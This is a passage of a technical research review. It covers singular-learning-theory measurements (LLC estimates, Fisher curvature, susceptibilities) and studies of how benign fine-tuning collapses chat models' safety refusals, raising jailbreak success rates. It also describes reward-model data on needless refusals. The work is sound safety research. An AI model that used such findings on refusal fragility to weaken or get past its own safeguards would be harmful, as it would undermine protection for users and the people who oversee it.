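| Measure | Own ablation effect, all 144 | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Own effect, 118 others | Median effect across the model |
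|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count of directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

Most of the agreement behind the Fisher trace's 0.51 reflects a trend that the components share, because a component's trace followed the median ablation effect across the whole model (last column) just as well as it followed the component's own effect. The traces of any two components had a typical correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.47 for their ablation effects. Some of the signal was still specific to the component. For 82% of the components, the trace matched their own effect better than it typically matched another's.

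A component's trace depends on the rest of the network as well as its own weights. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that combined weights from an earlier and a later checkpoint. About 21% of the change in the trace came from the component's own weights, 35% from earlier parts of the network, which determine its input, and 44% from later parts, which determine how its output affects the prediction. By the same logic, fine-tuning could change how stiff a head looks on harmful prompts without changing the head itself.

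The count of directions is more specific to each component, but changes in the count were almost unrelated to changes in importance among the 26 components that carry out the task, where the count should have worked best. The contrast with the other 118 components also appeared among the heads and the MLPs separately, so it doesn't come from mixing the two kinds. Ji and colleagues conclude that the 26 components became more important by acting more strongly along directions that the task already constrained. That raises the trace without changing the count. If safety training strengthens refusal in the same way, a researcher looking for a rise in the coefficient would miss it.

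The gain Fisher has by far the best results, but it is nearly an ablation itself. It measures the effect of slightly changing the size of a component's output, while an ablation reduces that output to zero. Its success shows that the effect of a small change predicts the effect of complete removal, at least for single components in this model. This is little evidence of which weight directions produce the output.

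The quartic part of the LLC estimate, which goes beyond curvature, is tiny at distances where the predictions stay intact. It also predicts causal roles poorly. After adjustment for the trace, components with a larger quartic part were slightly less important (a correlation of −0.24).

The quartic part correlated at 0.50 with the SGLD estimates from the chains that had wrecked the model. Those estimates in turn correlated at 0.46 with how well the distance to the last open bracket could be read from the model's activations, which no local measure tracked. That correlation fell to 0.02 for changes between neighboring checkpoints, so both quantities may simply have risen over training.

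### Heads that cover for each other

The ablations and estimates discussed so far treat one component at a time. The eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B show what this can miss. The table compares the effects of removing them separately and together, measured by the drop in the model's preference for the correct closing bracket. It also compares the LLC estimate for the group with the sum of the eight separate estimates, measured on another batch of strings.

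| Training step | Sum of eight separate removals | Removing all eight | Sum of eight LLC estimates | LLC estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | −0.08 | 1.38 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| 32,000 | 0.08 | 2.80 | 1.84 | 1.80 |
| 143,000 | 1.33 | 1.56 | 4.14 | 3.90 |

At step 32,000, removing any one head made little difference, but removing all eight reduced the model's preference for the right bracket by 2.80, out of a total of 3.55. The heads must have been compensating for each other. Cancellation can't explain the gap, because the separate effects add up to only 0.46 even when their signs are ignored. By the end of training, the separate effects added up to almost the effect of removing all eight heads, although the intact model's preference was about the same as before.

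Measuring geometry one component at a time also failed to capture the group's importance. Changes in the eight heads' summed Fisher traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate effects, but at only 0.03 with changes in their joint effect.

Measuring the heads as a group didn't reveal their redundancy either. At step 32,000, when the heads were most redundant, the group estimate was only 2% below the sum of the separate estimates. The gap was widest at the end of training, when they were least redundant. A gap means that the heads share constraints on small changes to their weights, which is different from one head being able to replace another.

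The earlier example of two backup weights, with output *a* + *b* − *ab* and both weights trained to 1, shows why small changes can be uninformative. Its loss is *u*²*v*², where *u* and *v* are the changes in the two weights, so a calculation from curvature gives zero even when both vary together. The exact coefficient is 1/2, but an LLC estimate with perfect draws is only about 0.06 at *r* = 0.1 and τ = 1,000. Reducing *r* to 0.025 and raising τ to 16,000, which keeps τ*r*² the same, lowers the estimate to about 0.006.

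Ji and colleagues also tested a measurement for pairs of components, in which they changed both outputs together by up to 5% and isolated the part of the response that neither component could produce alone. This correlated only weakly with the extra effect of removing both components. The correlations were between 0.14 and 0.16 for 43 pairs from the circuit, on three fresh batches of strings, and about 0.05 for matched control pairs.

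If refusal has backups of this kind, a scan of single components on harmful prompts would rate each of them as free to change. Any one of them could be changed alone without losing refusal, but fine-tuning usually changes all the components at once and could disable the whole group. The scan would then make fine-tuning look safer than it is.

A better approach would be to remove one component and then scan the others again. In the example, setting *a* to zero leaves an output of just *b*. If the target stays at 1, the coefficient of *b* rises from 0 to 1/2, and its curvature is no longer zero. A full search would still take a lot of compute, since it needs 143 new scans for each of the 144 components. One could start by removing all the heads in one layer at a time and checking whether the model still refuses, which takes only 16 tests in Pythia-1B. That would find a group like the one in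 the first layer but could miss backups spread over several layers.

The Pythia-1B results also suggest repeating such a search after each round of training. The first-layer heads went from being redundant to mattering individually, while the model's preference for the right bracket stayed about the same. Two versions of a chat model could likewise refuse equally often but depend on different sets of components.

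### No published measurement on harmful prompts

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published measurement of a data-refined LLC on harmful prompts. The closest work is a proposal by Estan Ruiz, *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment*, a project page for the LOGML summer school on geometry and machine learning that reports no results. Ruiz suggests fine-tuning base models with different safety techniques and tracking how the LLC changes with the weights, to see whether those changes are related to how vulnerable each model is to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

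The proposal doesn't specify harmful prompts as the data for the LLC, and Wang and colleagues' results on a small model suggest that a whole-model coefficient on general text would be too coarse. The shared trend in Pythia-1B is another reason for caution. Any fine-tuning might change the LLC, so a change during safety training would mean little without a second copy of the model fine-tuned for equally long on harmless data. With only a few safety techniques to compare, a correlation between the LLC and jailbreak success could arise by chance.

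An easier first study would copy the design of the bracket experiment. It would ablate the components of a small chat model, one at a time and in groups, and compare the effects on harmful prompts with the LLC estimates and Fisher traces on the same prompts. Repeating the comparison on matched harmless requests would show whether any agreement was specific to refusal.

Estan Ruiz also suggests looking for refusal with susceptibilities, which measure how a quantity averaged over the local posterior responds to a small shift in the data. With them, a researcher could run the sampler on ordinary text and study harmful prompts afterward.

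## Sampling on ordinary data and measuring on harmful prompts

A data-refined LLC on harmful prompts uses the loss on those prompts both to sample weight settings and to score them. It measures how many directions in weight space the prompts constrain, whether or not ordinary text constrains the same directions. One can instead sample weight settings using the loss on ordinary data, then measure their loss on harmful prompts. This cross-measurement is large if many weight settings that still work on ordinary data do badly on harmful prompts, so it shows how much performance on harmful prompts can degrade while the model still works on ordinary data.

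### What ordinary data leave unprotected

Suppose both losses are quadratic near the trained weights, with Hessian *H*ₒ on ordinary data and *H*ₕ on harmful prompts. If the trained weights are at a minimum of the ordinary loss, the local posterior for ordinary data is a bell curve with covariance matrix (τ*H*ₒ + *I*/*r*²)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix. The expected rise in the harmful-prompt loss is then

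½ tr[*H*ₕ (τ*H*ₒ + *I*/*r*²)⁻¹],

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

In the earlier two-weight example, the ordinary loss has curvature 10 in *u* and none in *v*. At τ = 100 and *r* = 1, sampling on ordinary data gives *u* a variance of about 0.001 and *v* a variance of 1. The table compares three cases in which the harmful-prompt loss has curvature 10 in a single weight.

| Weight that harmful prompts constrain | Harmful prompts in the ordinary data | LLC estimate on harmful prompts | Expected rise in harmful-prompt loss |
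|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | None | 0.4995 | 0.005 |
| *v* | One in 10,000 | 0.4995 | 4.5 |
| *v* | None | 0.4995 | 5.0 |

The LLC estimate is the same in every row, but the cross-measurement varies by a factor of about a thousand. In the middle row, a few harmful prompts in the ordinary data barely protect *v* at this τ. Raising τ to 10,000 would lower the expected rise in that row to 0.45.

Along directions that ordinary data do not constrain, the result is proportional to *r*², so its absolute size means little. Dividing it by ½*r*² tr(*H*ₕ), the rise expected if only the localization term constrained the weights, gives an unprotected share of 0.1%, 91% and 100% in the three rows.

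Unlike the refined LLC, the cross-measurement also doesn't need the trained weights to be at a minimum of the harmful-prompt loss. A slope in that loss raises it on one side of the trained weights and lowers it equally on the other, so the effect averages to zero. A slope in the ordinary loss would still matter because it would shift the whole bell curve, but using the own-prediction loss on ordinary data removes that slope.

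Benign fine-tuning resembles the cross-measurement more than it resembles the refined LLC, because harmless data don't constrain *v*. The refined LLC samples only weight settings that do fairly well on harmful prompts, and fine-tuning has no such restriction. The resemblance is loose, though, because the sampler moves equally far on average along every free direction, while fine-tuning follows the gradients of its own task and might never move *v*. Predicting the effect of a particular data set also requires knowing which way it pushes the weights.

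### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, take the new data into account with susceptibilities, which they borrow from physics. There, a susceptibility describes, for example, how much a material's magnetization changes when someone applies a weak magnetic field. Here, the shift in the data takes the place of the field. Let *q* be the original data distribution and *q*′ another one, and mix in a share *h* of the new data:

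*q*ₕ = (1 − *h*)*q* + *hq*′.

Then choose an observable φ, which can be any number that depends on the weights, such as the loss on harmful prompts. The susceptibility is the rate at which its average over the local posterior changes as *h* rises from zero, divided by *n*β. It equals a covariance:

χ = (1/*n*β) d⟨φ⟩/d*h* = −Cov[φ, Δ*L*],

where ⟨φ⟩ is the average and Δ*L* is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data.

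The covariance appears because mixing in new data multiplies the probability of each weight setting by exp(−*n*β*h*Δ*L*). Suppose there are only two equally probable settings, with φ values of 1 and 3 and Δ*L* values of 0.2 and 0.4. The covariance is 0.1, so χ is −0.1. At *n*β*h* = 1, the probabilities become 0.55 and 0.45, and the average of φ falls from 2 to 1.9, which matches χ. A single set of draws from the original posterior is enough for any number of data sets, provided one records each draw's loss on every data set.

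Baker and colleagues study an attention head with an observable that measures how much the training loss rises when only that head's weights change. The average of this observable, multiplied by *n*β, is the usual estimate of the head's weight-refined LLC. The observable's susceptibility therefore describes roughly how the head's LLC would change if the data shifted. They usually shift the data toward a single token in its context, which gives one susceptibility for each pair of token and head.

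They subtract each head's average over all tokens before interpreting the sign, so the sign is relative to how the head responds to other tokens. A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less probable, so the head probably helps to predict it, which they call "expression". A positive value means that those changes tend to make the token more probable, so the head normally lowers its probability, which they call "suppression".

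### Response matrices

A response matrix collects these values, with a row for each token and a column for each component. Baker and colleagues computed one for the two-layer, 3-million-weight transformer in which earlier work had identified the induction heads. They used 20,000 tokens from each of several data sets, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation.

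The first pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly uniform across heads and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven in all four training runs. In the data, it contrasted repeated sequences with word endings. The third pattern corresponded loosely to bracket matching.

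This is a good result for a method that had no information about which heads belonged together. But the known circuit appeared in a pattern that accounted for very little of the variation, and the researchers recognized it because earlier ablations had already identified the heads. A pattern related to refusal could be equally small and harder to recognize. The susceptibilities also correlated very little with the change in each token's loss after ablation, so they contain different information, and ablation can't directly confirm them.

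*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) followed the susceptibilities through training and found a previously unknown structure for counting spacing tokens. Training runs with different random seeds developed in similar ways.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for smaller groups of tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. They computed 780,000 response vectors, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile, and linked each vector to its nearest neighbors. Their algorithm then searched this network for clusters with many links inside and few links out, and found 510. Some clusters contain a single token in a particular role. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark emphasis are in different clusters, as are decimal points and full stops.

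Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters with the modes that Chen and Murfet defined. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar statistical reasons, the theory predicts similar response vectors, even if the tokens differ. About half the clusters matched features that another method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in the activations of Pythia-70M. The clusters also remained coherent in larger Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights. So it seems plausible that the word "I" at the start of a refusal would respond differently from "I" at the start of a story, but this is a guess because the Pythia models have no safety training.

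### Covariances between prompts

The rows and columns can both be prompts. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) compute the covariance between the losses on every pair of inputs as the weights vary over the local posterior. If two tasks depend on entirely separate weights, the covariance between the loss on an input from one task and the loss on an input from the other should be zero. They tested this prediction on a small transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97. Over 10,000 inputs, covariances between the tasks clustered tightly around zero, and those within a task were much larger. The test is only partial because they don't know whether the model uses separate weights for the two tasks.

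Two losses can have zero covariance even if they depend on the same weights. In the earlier example, the ordinary loss was (*u*+*v*)² and the harmful-prompt loss was (*u*−*v*)². Both depend on both weights, but their covariance is zero because *u*+*v* and *u*−*v* vary independently in the local posterior. Covariance therefore detects separate directions, which are what matter for fine-tuning. It can also be tiny when the losses share a direction, because sampling on ordinary data allows little movement along it. The correlation, which Adam and colleagues also use, distinguishes this case from separate directions. It is 1 if both losses depend only on *u*, and 0 if one depends only on *u* and the other only on *v*.

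*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same covariance to estimate how a training example affects the loss on a test example. The classical method inverts the Hessian, which is impossible when some directions are flat. Kreer, Wu and colleagues tested their method by retraining a small image classifier on many random subsets of its data and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. Their method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical method.

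However, their method did worse than EK-FAC when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, and they attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models. This test is closer to benign fine-tuning than the image experiments are. A curvature-based method may be the safer choice for a chat model until the samplers improve.

### Choosing data to change the model

If susceptibilities predict how a model responds to its data, they can also be used to find data that would produce a desired response. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. They specify how the observables should change, then use a pseudo-inverse of the response matrix to find the smallest change in the data that would, to first order, produce those changes. Training a new model on the changed data tests the prediction.

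They first applied this to the induction circuit in the 3-million-weight transformer. They chose the tokens most closely tied to the circuit in the response matrix and multiplied the training loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models at each setting. With a factor of 0, induction heads almost never formed. Larger factors made them form earlier, and models trained with a factor of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

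A second experiment used a task with two possible solutions. Models had to decide whether strings of brackets were correctly nested, but every training string could also be classified by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets. To find out which rule each model had learned, the researchers tested it on strings with equal counts but incorrect nesting. A score near 1 indicated the nesting rule and a score near 0 the counting rule.

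Models trained on the original data scored 0.310 on average. Wang and Murfet then added strings that, according to the susceptibilities, would raise the LLC of the nesting solution and so make it less likely to emerge. All 100 models trained on these data learned to count, with an average score of 0.004. Adding strings chosen to raise the LLC of the counting solution instead increased the average score to 0.497.

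The second change was in the intended direction, but the LLC of the counting solution fell when it was predicted to rise. The LLC of the nesting solution fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order prediction. So a retraining experiment can succeed even when the measured susceptibilities don't explain why.

### A reward model tested on harmful prompts

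*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applies the method to a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train a chat model to give better ones. These models learn from pairs of answers, one marked as preferred, and often come to favor long or heavily formatted answers. The researchers trained theirs from Gemma 2 9B, Google's 9-billion-weight chat model, on 74,508 pairs.

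They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a set of 1,327 prompts with good and bad answers in different styles. The good answer is longer or more heavily formatted in Easy comparisons, and the bad answer is in Hard ones. The original reward model preferred the good answer in 87.6% of Easy comparisons and 42.4% of Hard ones.

This study comes closest to the cross-measurement. The researchers drew weight settings using the loss on the training pairs and recorded the losses on RM-Bench, which includes 284 harmful requests that a model should refuse and 157 prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. But they used the covariances to choose training data and did not look for the weights that refusal depends on.

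Their first target had three observables: the losses on Easy comparisons, Hard comparisons, and a Normal set with matched styles. The researchers aimed to raise the Easy loss and lower the other two. The calculation gave each training pair a weight, and they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 5.3% of pairs with a negative weight. A second target had fifteen observables, with separate losses for chat, code, math, harmful prompts, and alarming but harmless prompts. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

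| Reweighting | Hard, all prompts | Easy, alarming but harmless prompts | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three observables | +14.2 | −44.1 | −1.4 |
| Three observables, some refusal pairs restored | +14.6 | −13.3 | −1.4 |
| Fifteen observables | +10.2 | −1.7 | −4.3 |

The first reweighting reduced the bias but badly damaged the model's judgment of harmless requests. The researchers traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. These pairs teach the model not to reward needless refusals. Their average weight was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and more than a quarter of them had swapped labels. Resetting their weights to 1 removed about two-thirds of the damage (second row).

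The response matrix helped the researchers find training data that affected judgments about refusal, and an intervention supported the finding. Averaging over prompts can hide damage, however. A single loss for all Easy comparisons hid the damage on harmless requests, and treating the categories separately mostly prevented that damage.

The result is a weaker test of the theory. The requested changes were about as large as the losses, far outside the range where a first-order prediction should hold. Wang, Donoway and Murfet therefore use the calculation only for the direction of the change and tune its size by experiment. They also consulted both benchmarks when choosing their settings. In a comparison run with weights based on length alone, accuracy rose by 30 points on Hard but fell by 41 points on Easy and 9.4 on RewardBench 2. Their own weights therefore captured more than length.

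Computing the response matrix took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. The same data weights also worked without recalculation on other Gemma 2 models, raising Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in the model with 2 billion parameters and 13.6 points in the one with 27 billion. The gain was only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture. Data weights that protect refusal in one model might therefore do little in a model from another family.

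### A response matrix for refusal

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a response matrix for a chat model's refusals. Researchers could build one whose columns are the model's components and whose rows are the opening tokens of answers to harmful prompts and to the matched controls described earlier. If a pattern across components appeared for harmful requests but not for other questions the model refuses, that would suggest the pattern is specific to harm. Researchers could then test this by ablating those components together.

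Whether a signal appears could depend on which tokens the loss covers. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a 15-million-weight transformer on grids in which a connected path of occupied cells runs from bottom to top. The susceptibility of the full loss mostly reflected how well the model had adjusted to grids of different density. When they counted only the loss on cells that had to be occupied to complete the path, the susceptibility suggested that sparser grids make the rule easier to learn, and retraining confirmed this. Studying refusals may likewise require counting only the loss on the few tokens that decide whether the model refuses.

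The usual observable for a component would miss the weights of most interest. In the two-weight example, changing *v* alone leaves the ordinary loss at zero, so an observable based on that loss has zero covariance with any prompt. Using the component's harmful-prompt loss as the observable avoids this problem.

But even the susceptibility of the harmful-prompt loss can have a misleading sign. Suppose a fine-tuning task has the loss 5(*v* − 0.1)². Training on it moves *v* from 0 to 0.1, which raises the harmful-prompt loss from 0 to 0.05. At *r* = 1, the susceptibility of that loss is −50, which predicts an improvement. That prediction is correct for the average over the local posterior, because the new task keeps *v* near 0.1, whereas before it could vary widely. The average loss falls from 5 toward 0.05, even though the model people use gets worse.

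The problem arises because the harmful-prompt loss has no slope at the trained weights, so a small displacement affects it only to second order. This is always true of the own-prediction loss. The refusal margin, which is the refusal logit minus the compliance logit, usually has a slope. If the margin is 2.2 − 10.5*v*, which corresponds to a refusal probability of 0.9 and a curvature of about 10 in the example, its susceptibility to the new task is −10.5, and the negative sign now correctly indicates weaker refusal.

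For quadratic losses and a margin that is linear in the weights, the susceptibility at a minimum of the ordinary loss is

χ = −*g*ᵀ(τ*H*ₒ + *I*/*r*²)⁻¹*g*′,

where *g* is the gradient of the margin and *g*′ is the gradient of the loss on the new data. This is a form of the classical influence function, and one can compute it from gradients and curvature without a sampler. It also shows which way the new data would push the weights: along −(τ*H*ₒ + *I*/*r*²)⁻¹*g*′. A matrix with one column per attention head doesn't show this.

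Researchers who use a sampler need enough draws to detect weak effects. The reward-model study recorded 400 draws from four chains. Even if those draws were independent, a correlation near zero would have a standard error of about 0.05, so a weak link between one training example and refusal could easily be missed. As with LLC estimates, researchers should also repeat the measurement at several values of *n*β and γ. Component observables multiply the compute required, because Baker and colleagues need a separate set of draws for each component. When researchers measure the loss or margin of the whole model, they can use the same draws for every prompt.

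## How stiff refusal is when measured on harmful prompts

Several groups have studied how a chat model's refusals respond to changes in its weights. Guo and colleagues measured curvature on refusals before and after safety training, and again after benign fine-tuning. Others moved the weights by known distances and counted how often the model still refused.

### Curvature before and after safety training

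Guo and colleagues tested two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested each as released and in two versions with additional safety training, one on 256 examples and one on about 10,000. The larger set pairs harmful requests with explicit refusals that GPT-4o wrote.

They measured curvature on 100 of these requests and, for comparison, on 100 science questions from SciQ. They built an empirical Fisher matrix for each weight matrix, using the written refusal or the correct answer as the label. They call the Fisher matrix's largest eigenvalue the sharpness, since it is the curvature along the stiffest direction. The layer numbers run up to 31, which fits Llama but not Qwen, so the curvature results appear to come from Llama alone.

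In the released model, much of the curvature on refusals lay along one direction per weight matrix. The table shows what fraction of the sum of the top 64 eigenvalues comes from the largest one and from the largest five.

| Part of the model | Refusals, largest | Science, largest | Refusals, top five | Science, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.491 | 0.271 | 0.657 | 0.516 |
| Layer 29 | 0.626 | 0.143 | 0.756 | 0.397 |
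| Layer 30 | 0.718 | 0.223 | 0.846 | 0.473 |
| Layer 31 (last) | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.555 | 0.365 |

The contrast shrinks to eight directions for refusals and 11 for science under a standard rule for deciding which eigenvalues matter. Some of the concentration may also come from the similar wording of the refusals.

Safety training on the 10,000 examples then lowered the sharpness on refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. If low curvature made refusals hard to disturb, the resulting model should have been very robust.

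### After 100 harmless examples

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark and general knowledge on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. All values are percentages.

| Version | ASR before | ASR after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
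|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 63.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 74.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 73.7 | 68.7 |

Llama's MMLU score also fell. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the version with 10,000 safety examples lost about 40% of its score above chance. Qwen lost only three to five points while its attack success rate rose by more than 55 points, so it is the clearer case of refusal breaking before other abilities.

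The method of safety training made little difference. The ASR rose from 0% to 67% for a version of Llama trained on preferences between answers instead of on written refusals. The harmless examples didn't have to be unusual either. When the researchers chose examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the ASR was mostly lower than with random examples but still above 52%.

After benign fine-tuning, sharpness on refusals rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes an MLP's result back into the network's running state. It kept falling in the middle layers. The researchers also trained a comparison version on science questions and gave it the same kind of fine-tuning. Its sharpness on science rose only 1.2-fold in the last layer, and its accuracy dropped from 90.9% to 77.4%.

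Guo and colleagues conclude that safety training builds a narrow route from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it. They think benign fine-tuning leaves the recognition intact but disrupts the last part of the route, where the rise in curvature makes refusal fragile.

### How much of this is confidence

The hundredfold flattening could come mostly from the model's growing confidence in the written refusals. The 100 requests come from the set the model had just trained on for five passes, and in the earlier two-outcome calculation, raising the refusal probability from 0.5 to 0.95 was enough to cause a hundredfold drop.

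Other networks behave the same way. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) shows mathematically that, under the cross-entropy loss, the gradient and Hessian both approach zero as the training loss does. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) gives an exact formula for the last layer of an image classifier, and curvature there also falls as predictions become confident.

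So the flattening doesn't show that the refusal margin became less sensitive to the weights. Measuring on harmful requests outside the training set would help, as would using the true Fisher. Guo and colleagues state their theory in terms of the true Fisher but measure the empirical one.

Confidence explains the later rise less well because, in the two-outcome calculation, it multiplies the curvature of every layer by the same factor, so it can't raise the last layer's curvature and lower that of the middle layers. It could account for the size of the rise. An 11.2-fold increase requires 1 − *p* to grow by a factor of 3.3, for example if the refusal probability falls from 0.95 to 0.83, which could easily happen in a model that has lost more than half its refusals. To explain the contrast between layers, either the margin itself became more sensitive to the last layer's weights, or different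 prompts and tokens now dominate the average. This contrast is the study's best evidence that fine-tuning changed something besides confidence.

The science comparison doesn't rule out lower confidence as the cause of the rise in sharpness. The model lost fewer correct answers than refusals, so its confidence in the correct answers probably fell less too. That would make sharpness rise less on the science questions regardless of the geometry. A fairer comparison would use a skill that fine-tuning had damaged as badly as refusal.

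### Whether the sharpness came first

The rise in curvature may also have followed the collapse in refusals rather than caused it. Guo and colleagues measured sharpness before fine-tuning, when it was low, and afterward, when most refusals were already gone. One would expect large gradients on written refusals from a model that no longer produces them. To explain the collapse, sharpness would have to rise while the model still refused, and checking that requires measurements partway through fine-tuning.

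Sharpness before fine-tuning poorly predicts how much damage fine-tuning does. In most layers, the released Llama had about a hundred times the sharpness of the version with 10,000 safety examples. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the ASR was 75.4% for the released Llama and 59.6% for the other version. After fine-tuning on Dolly, another set of harmless instructions, the ASRs were 66.9% and 64.5%.

Guo and colleagues also tried two gentler kinds of fine-tuning on the version with 10,000 safety examples. The ASR stayed at 11.0% with LoRA, which restricts each update to a small number of directions per weight matrix, and reached 42.1% with ASAM, which steers training toward flat regions. They attribute both improvements to lower sharpness near the output, but they report no Fisher measurements for these runs, and ASAM was less effective than LoRA even though it targets sharpness directly. LoRA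 may simply have disturbed the model less, since it also left MMLU slightly higher than before. With 5,000 harmless examples, the ASR rose to 31.2% even under LoRA.

High curvature may make the damage easier to repair, because if the gradients on refusals are large, a few training steps on them will change the model quickly. Ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after the 100-example runs.

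### Copying the last layer's state

Guo and colleagues read the refusal and compliance logits from the network's state at each layer to find where refusal fails. In the fine-tuned model the refusal logit still rose through the later layers, but the compliance logit rose earlier and went higher.

They then used activation patching, which copies one model's state into another at a single layer. Copying the last layer's state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the answer begins, restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. Only a normalization step and the output matrix follow the last layer, so copying its state copies nearly the whole prediction. The result would have been close to 100% wherever the damage had occurred, so it doesn't show that the last layer is responsible.

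The trend across layers is more informative. Copying states from earlier layers restored less of the margin. If fine-tuning had done all its damage in the first half of the network, copying a state from the middle should have restored most of the margin. The trend supports the view that late computation matters, although later layers also draw on other token positions, which the researchers did not copy. A more direct test would restore only the last down-projection's weights and count how many refusals return.

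### A landscape that looks unchanged

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*. They moved the weights of Llama-3 8B along two directions computed from gradients, mapped the loss on a 20 × 20 grid, and compared the maps before and after fine-tuning on Dolly. The curvature pattern differed by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general instructions. They infer that safety behavior survives fine-tuning but moves to less influential parts of weight space.

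The two studies can both be right. Bach and colleagues compare maps by their correlation, which ignores overall scale, so their comparison would show no difference if curvature rose elevenfold across the whole map. Their loss also measures how well the model predicts harmful text, not whether it refuses. In their own tests, fine-tuning on Dolly raised the share of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5% in the closely related Llama-3.1 8B. The loss landscape on harmful text can therefore keep its shape while the model becomes much worse at refusing.

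### Random changes and the safety basin

Curvature describes only the effect of very small changes to the weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested larger changes on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They picked a random direction, scaled it to the size of the weights in each layer, and moved the weights forward and backward along it by up to half that size. At each step they counted how many of 80 harmful prompts the model no longer refused.

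The ASR barely changed close to the trained weights, but further out it jumped to a high level almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin and summarize it with the VISAGE score, which averages 100 minus the ASR over the sampled changes. Higher values mean a deeper or wider basin. Later work still uses the score. For example, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) averages over 100 random directions.

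A model's VISAGE score contains information that its attack success rate (ASR) does not. Bach and colleagues compared two ways of protecting a fine-tuned Qwen model. The resulting models had ASRs of 3.4% and 1.5%, but their VISAGE scores were much further apart, at 32.1 and 56.1.

The basin depends on the prompts as well as the weights. Removing the default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, lowered one Mistral model's score from 74.1 to 20.8. Small random changes to the weights often made LLaMA2 refuse jailbreaks that had worked on the original model, though this test used only six prompts. A plausible reason is that an optimized jailbreak only just gets past the refusal boundary, whereas the model refuses ordinary harmful requests by a wide margin.

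Peng and colleagues considered the basin shape unique to safety because general abilities declined gradually under the same changes. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) say the difference arose because the earlier study scored general abilities by likelihood, which varies smoothly. When they scored each answer as right or wrong, knowledge, mathematics and coding also had flat basins with steep edges.

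They argue that the basin isn't just an effect of thresholds, because random changes altered the wording of refusals without turning them into compliance. But every altered refusal they print begins with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with" and differs only after that. Thresholds would produce this pattern if the model had a large margin for the opening words and small ones for the later words.

In Chen and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models, the safety basin was about as wide as the basin for basic knowledge. The edge of the safety basin may therefore be where random noise damages the whole model, in which case it would reveal little about the weights refusal depends on. Two findings count against this explanation. Peng and colleagues' models still wrote fluently when the ASR was high, and the safety basin of Chen and colleagues' Mistral model was narrower than its basin for basic knowledge.

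### Why random changes miss stiff directions

A model can tolerate almost every random change and still be fragile along a few directions. Take a Fisher matrix *F* for *d* weights, with largest eigenvalue λ₁. A step of length *R* along the stiffest direction produces a divergence of about ½*R*²λ₁. A random step of the same length spreads itself evenly over all *d* directions on average, so its expected divergence is

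½ *R*² tr(*F*)/*d*.

The stiffest direction is therefore more sensitive than a random direction, on average, by a factor of *d*λ₁/tr(*F*). Since the divergence grows with the square of the distance, a random step has to be longer by the square root of this factor to have the same expected effect.

A down-projection in Llama-3.1-8B has about 58.7 million weights. If the largest eigenvalue holds 0.491 of the total, as it did on average for refusals in Guo and colleagues' results, the factor is about 29 million, and a random step must be about 5,400 times as long. For science, with a share of 0.271, a random step must be about 4,000 times as long. So extreme sensitivity along a few directions is not special to refusal, and the difference between the two tasks is small by comparison.

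Part of the effect comes from the measurement itself. With only 100 gradients, the largest eigenvalue must be at least a hundredth of the sum of all the eigenvalues. In a matrix of this size, that alone makes the ratio of distances at least 770.

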